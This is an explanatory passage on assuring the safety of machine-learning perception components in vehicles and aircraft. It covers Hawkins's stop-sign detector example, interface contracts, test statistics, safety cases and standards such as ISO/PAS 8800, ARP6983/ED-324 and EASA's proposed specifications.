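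Hawkins (2025) worked through the development of a stop sign detector for cars in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The vehicle-level analysis sets a similar target, a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert this into a probability per sign. They then use the image rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement for single images, which is that the detector must find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.

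Hawkins gives the 95% without the arithmetic behind it, and the last conversion loses information, because a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every image of that sign also meets the requirement. Another requirement, apparently meant to limit false detections to 1% of images, would allow a false detection about every three seconds at 30 images a second, so later software has to filter them out. Hawkins combines the requirements for misses, false detections and position into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and notes that developers have to justify that this threshold satisfies all three.

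### A guarantee and an assumption at one interface

A share of the target is useful only if the team responsible for a stage knows what it will receive and what it has to deliver. Engineers can write this down as a contract. For the car's detector, part of it might read:

- Assumption: the detector receives at least 30 correctly prepared images a second, from a camera that has passed its dirt and calibration checks.
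- Guarantee: if a pedestrian comes into view in the lane less than 40 metres ahead, the detector reports her in six successive images within 0.45 seconds, in all but 7 of 100,000 encounters.

The rest of the path needs 0.2 seconds, so the total of 0.65 just fits into the 0.66 available. Before the car is built, anyone who checks the assumed image rate against the camera's data sheet will see that the camera delivers only 15 images a second at dusk. The designers could keep the higher rate and accept darker images, require fewer detections, or lower the speed from 15 to 14 metres per second, which would be enough.

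Imrie and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Burton and colleagues to assure automated driving with contracts of this kind. The weakness of such contracts is that they can leave out assumptions nobody has written down. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls a 1995 project in which Garlan and colleagues built a system from components designed for reuse. The components' message protocols did not match, and several of them tried to control the same main loop. The components' developers had documented them in good faith but didn't know these properties would cause conflicts.

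### Evidence for each stage

| Stage | Suitable evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Laboratory measurements, hardware failure records | Dirt and light in service |
| Pre-processing | Code review, tests against requirements, comparison with the training software | Whether the requirements are right |
| Model | Statistical tests on whole encounters, separately for each condition | Conditions missing from the data |
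| Execution | Fault injection, timing on the product's chip | Faults nobody injected |
| Post-processing | Code verification, replay of detections with gaps and delays | Unexpected patterns of detections |
| Brakes | Bench and track tests, failure records | Unusual road surfaces and wear |
| Whole path | Closed-loop simulation, track tests, road data | Rare events, and differences between simulation and road |

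Code verification can show that a resizing routine meets its specification for every permitted input. The National Academies point out that a learned component has no such written specification. Its training examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete, so engineers have to rely mainly on testing.

The tests have to cover combinations of conditions. Hawkins lists six features of the road scene, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or some 1,200 per kind, too few to show each kind of sign even once in every combination. Some combinations can't occur, but Hawkins still had to add artificial rain, fog and glare. In a separate robustness test, the chosen model met its required score only up to half of the full haze scale. The system's designers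 need to know that limit because the car has to recognise thicker haze and respond to it.

Fault injection tests whether a safeguard works. In the car example, a tester could freeze the camera, delay an image, or delete the fifth detection in every sequence of six. These tests don't measure how often the safeguard will be needed.

In a closed-loop simulation, engineers can repeat the dusk encounter thousands of times with different clothing, speeds and parked vehicles. The results apply to the road only if the detector responds to simulated dusk as it does to real dusk. Engineers can check this by recording real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing the detector's output on the two versions. Road data show which situations occur and how often, so they are best for checking the assumptions behind all the other evidence.

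### How many trials without a failure?

It might seem simpler to skip the analysis and test the finished car until everybody is satisfied. For strict targets, this takes too long. If the car fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs this to be at most 5%:

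*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

| Claim | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 30,000 encounters |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |

A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to complete 300 million hours. A single failure raises the amount of testing required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. The trials also have to resemble actual use, and the system has to stay the same until they end, but few driving systems go even one year without changes.

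Splitting the target increases the number of encounters needed, because the model's share of 7 × 10⁻⁵ is stricter than the target for the whole car. Demonstrating it takes about 43,000 encounters instead of 30,000. However, engineers can test the model on recorded scenes and verify the ordinary software by other means. They can also concentrate the tests on difficult conditions. If one encounter in 50 happens at dusk, a tester who records only at dusk gets 50 times as many dusk trials from the same number of encounters.

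Two independent channels would reduce the testing required much further. If each may fail in one of 100 encounters, 300 failure-free trials per channel would support a joint failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. But the argument then depends mainly on the assumption that the channels fail independently, and 300 trials provide almost no evidence about that.

### Safety cases

No single analysis or test covers everything, so developers combine them in a safety case. This starts with a main claim, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians in its operating domain". Narrower claims about each stage and how the stages fit together support the main claim, and each is listed with its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence and check whether the evidence supports it. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires developers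 to document design decisions, risk assessments and tests in this way.

Gaps often occur at the boundaries between safety arguments. Hawkins's argument covers the requirements, data, training and verification of the stop sign detector. It leaves hardware faults, and systematic faults in the computer that runs the network, to be dealt with elsewhere, which is a reasonable division of work. AMLAS, the method from the University of York that Imrie and colleagues extend, also assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the overall safety case. An assessor therefore has to check that the overall case addresses those faults and justifies those requirements. Otherwise, the car may be unsafe even if the detector meets every requirement in its own safety case.

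Independent reviewers are more likely to find such gaps. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since disagreement between the teams would point to something missing from the requirements.

### What the car standards require

ISO published PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It includes a cause-and-effect chain that connects root causes to errors and their effects on safety. In the terms Hawkins uses, the dusk example could run as follows:

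1. The training data contain few people in dark clothing at dusk (root cause).
2. The network is weak at detecting them (functional insufficiency).
3. A pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk (triggering condition).
4. The network misses her (AI error).
5. The car does not brake (hazard).

Engineers can break the chain at different points. Better training data reduce the insufficiency, a rule against driving at dusk avoids the trigger, and a second sensor can keep the error from becoming a hazard.

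Several requirements that Hawkins quotes from PAS 8800 concern the whole path. Developers must identify the differences between the development environment and the product's computer, and evaluate how they affect safety. They must test components alone and in the integrated AI system, then confirm that the system meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. If it meets them for only some inputs, they must report this to the engineers of the surrounding system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that PAS 8800 recommends deriving new safety requirements from insufficiencies discovered during operation.

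Several documents still apply to the path. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers pre-processing without AI, even within an AI system, while PAS 8800 covers the model. ISO 21448 also applies to systems with complex sensors. A resizing routine could therefore pass its assessment as ordinary software and still differ from the one used in training. Only comparing the environments or running the integrated test would reveal the mismatch.

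The BSI example shows how much these requirements depend on judgement. One data requirement is that the training images must represent those from the vehicle's camera. The data came from a different camera, but Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. That seems a weak justification, because colour processing and exposure can strongly affect a detector. Imrie and colleagues, including Hawkins, give a stricter example of such a requirement, which is that the data must be collected with the same camera model that the finished system uses.

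PAS 8800 is voluntary, but a carmaker can make it binding on a supplier by contract, and after an accident a court may treat it as evidence of good practice.

### General and aviation standards

For other industries, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes risk factors and methods but contains no requirements. The TS 22440 series is meant to add them. Its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. According to the ISO/IEC project description, engineers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI notes that the series also covers how security threats affect safety. Part 3 will contain worked examples.

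In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint guideline, ARP6983/ED-324. Its unit of assessment is the "machine learning constituent", which includes the models and the data processing they need to run, much like Pai's component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, says developers still have to assess the hazards of the aircraft function first. If the result calls for a development assurance level above C, they cannot use the guideline. This would exclude the sign reader for fully autonomous taxiing, which can need level B or A. The first issue also covers only models that are trained on labelled data and do not learn in service, and it leaves out security and human factors.

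The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date has moved from June 2026 to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers must take the Act's rules for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation law, but the rules do not apply directly to aircraft. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA still had to respond to the comments it had received, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

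In the concept paper that guides developers in the meantime, EASA already asks them to define an operating domain for the AI component as well as for the aircraft. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this domain also determines which data developers select and collect. The latest draft, on which EASA (2026) took comments until August, extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

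| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; full standard in preparation | Voluntary |
| BSI use case | Published January 2025 | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Voluntary once published |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for December 2026 | Voluntary, unless regulators accept it as a way to comply |
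| EASA specifications | Proposed November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | None until adopted |
| National Academies report | Published 2025 | Advice only |

The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training favours common cases over rare ones. They go further than the others by calling for a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain, with separate targets for separate scenarios. A single average such as Hawkins's 0.90 would not meet that requirement, although Hawkins also tests the score under different conditions.

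### After a change

Test evidence applies only to the version tested. After changing a stage, engineers have to repeat the tests of that stage and every later one, unless they can show that the changed stage's output is the same as before.

| Change | Tests of the stage itself | Tests further along the path |
|---|---|---|
| New camera | Calibration, image quality, timing, dirt check | All model tests on images from the new camera, then the whole path |
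| New resizing routine | Comparison with the old output, running time | None for accuracy if every output is identical; otherwise the model and the whole path |
| New threshold | Misses and false alarms, recalculated from stored scores | Confirmation, delays, closed-loop driving |
| New model | Statistical tests, conversion, running time on the chip | Plausibility checks, tracking, decision rules, shared misses with other channels, the whole path |

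A new threshold takes little work to assess at first, because engineers can apply it to the network's stored scores, which stay the same. But the new threshold also affects how soon the car reacts, so engineers must then run the closed-loop tests.

Contracts at the interfaces can limit how much needs retesting after a change. If a new detector still meets its guarantee, the brakes need no new bench tests. But later software may depend on behaviour that the contract doesn't mention. Shaw reports a case from a semiconductor factory in which other programs compensated for a bug. When a developer fixed the bug, those corrections caused errors. Similarly, a tracker tuned to a detector that places people half a metre too far away could misplace them when given a more accurate detector. Some tests of the whole path are therefore necessary even after an improvement.

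Changes to data, including calibration values, thresholds and network weights, need the same treatment as changes to code. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's summary, the company first explained that it had validated the code months earlier and had released only data.

Frequent retraining makes this harder. The National Academies want systems on open roads to be retrained when they meet new kinds of objects, but each new model needs fresh evidence. Developers can reuse the 43,000 recorded encounters, although a model tuned repeatedly against the same recordings will eventually do better on them than on the road. Developers therefore need to withhold some recordings from the training team and replace them from time to time.

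### Cost, secrecy, doubtful numbers and field data

Developers of some products can rightly object that all this costs too much. Tens of thousands of labelled encounters are a heavy burden for a small company, and an alert that only assists an attentive pilot does not need them. The aviation draft accordingly sets stricter requirements where a failure would be more severe. For a driverless car that could kill a pedestrian, high cost is a poor reason to skip the evidence, though it can justify simplifying the function or adding an override that can be analysed.

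Suppliers often refuse to disclose their networks and training data. A carmaker can still assess much of the system without the weights, but it needs the supplier's guarantee, assumptions and known weaknesses, along with test results for each condition and notice of every change. PAS 8800 requires suppliers who follow it to report known limitations. An independent assessor can inspect the rest in confidence. If a supplier won't provide even the assumptions, the carmaker can only test the unit from outside, and it won't learn, for example, that the training images came from another camera.

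A model's failure probability depends on the mix of scenes it processes, so 7 × 10⁻⁵ looks far more precise than it is. The National Academies also find that nobody can check before release whether the training data contain all the important kinds of variation. The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE describes a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like other software, but also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. Still, even a rough budget is useful because it exposes plans that cannot work, such as one whose delay exceeds the available time, and shows where an improvement would matter most. The numbers should come with the conditions they apply to and should not be the only argument for safety.

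Other critics would give field data more weight than analysis, because real roads produce situations that no analyst has imagined. They have a point, since investigators learned about the A330's 1.2-second flaw from an accident and not from Airbus's safety assessment. But the public bears the risk while a company collects the data. Field data can also refute a claim of safety much more easily than they can support one. A few collisions in a million hours would discredit a claimed rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, while a million hours without a collision would support only a rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
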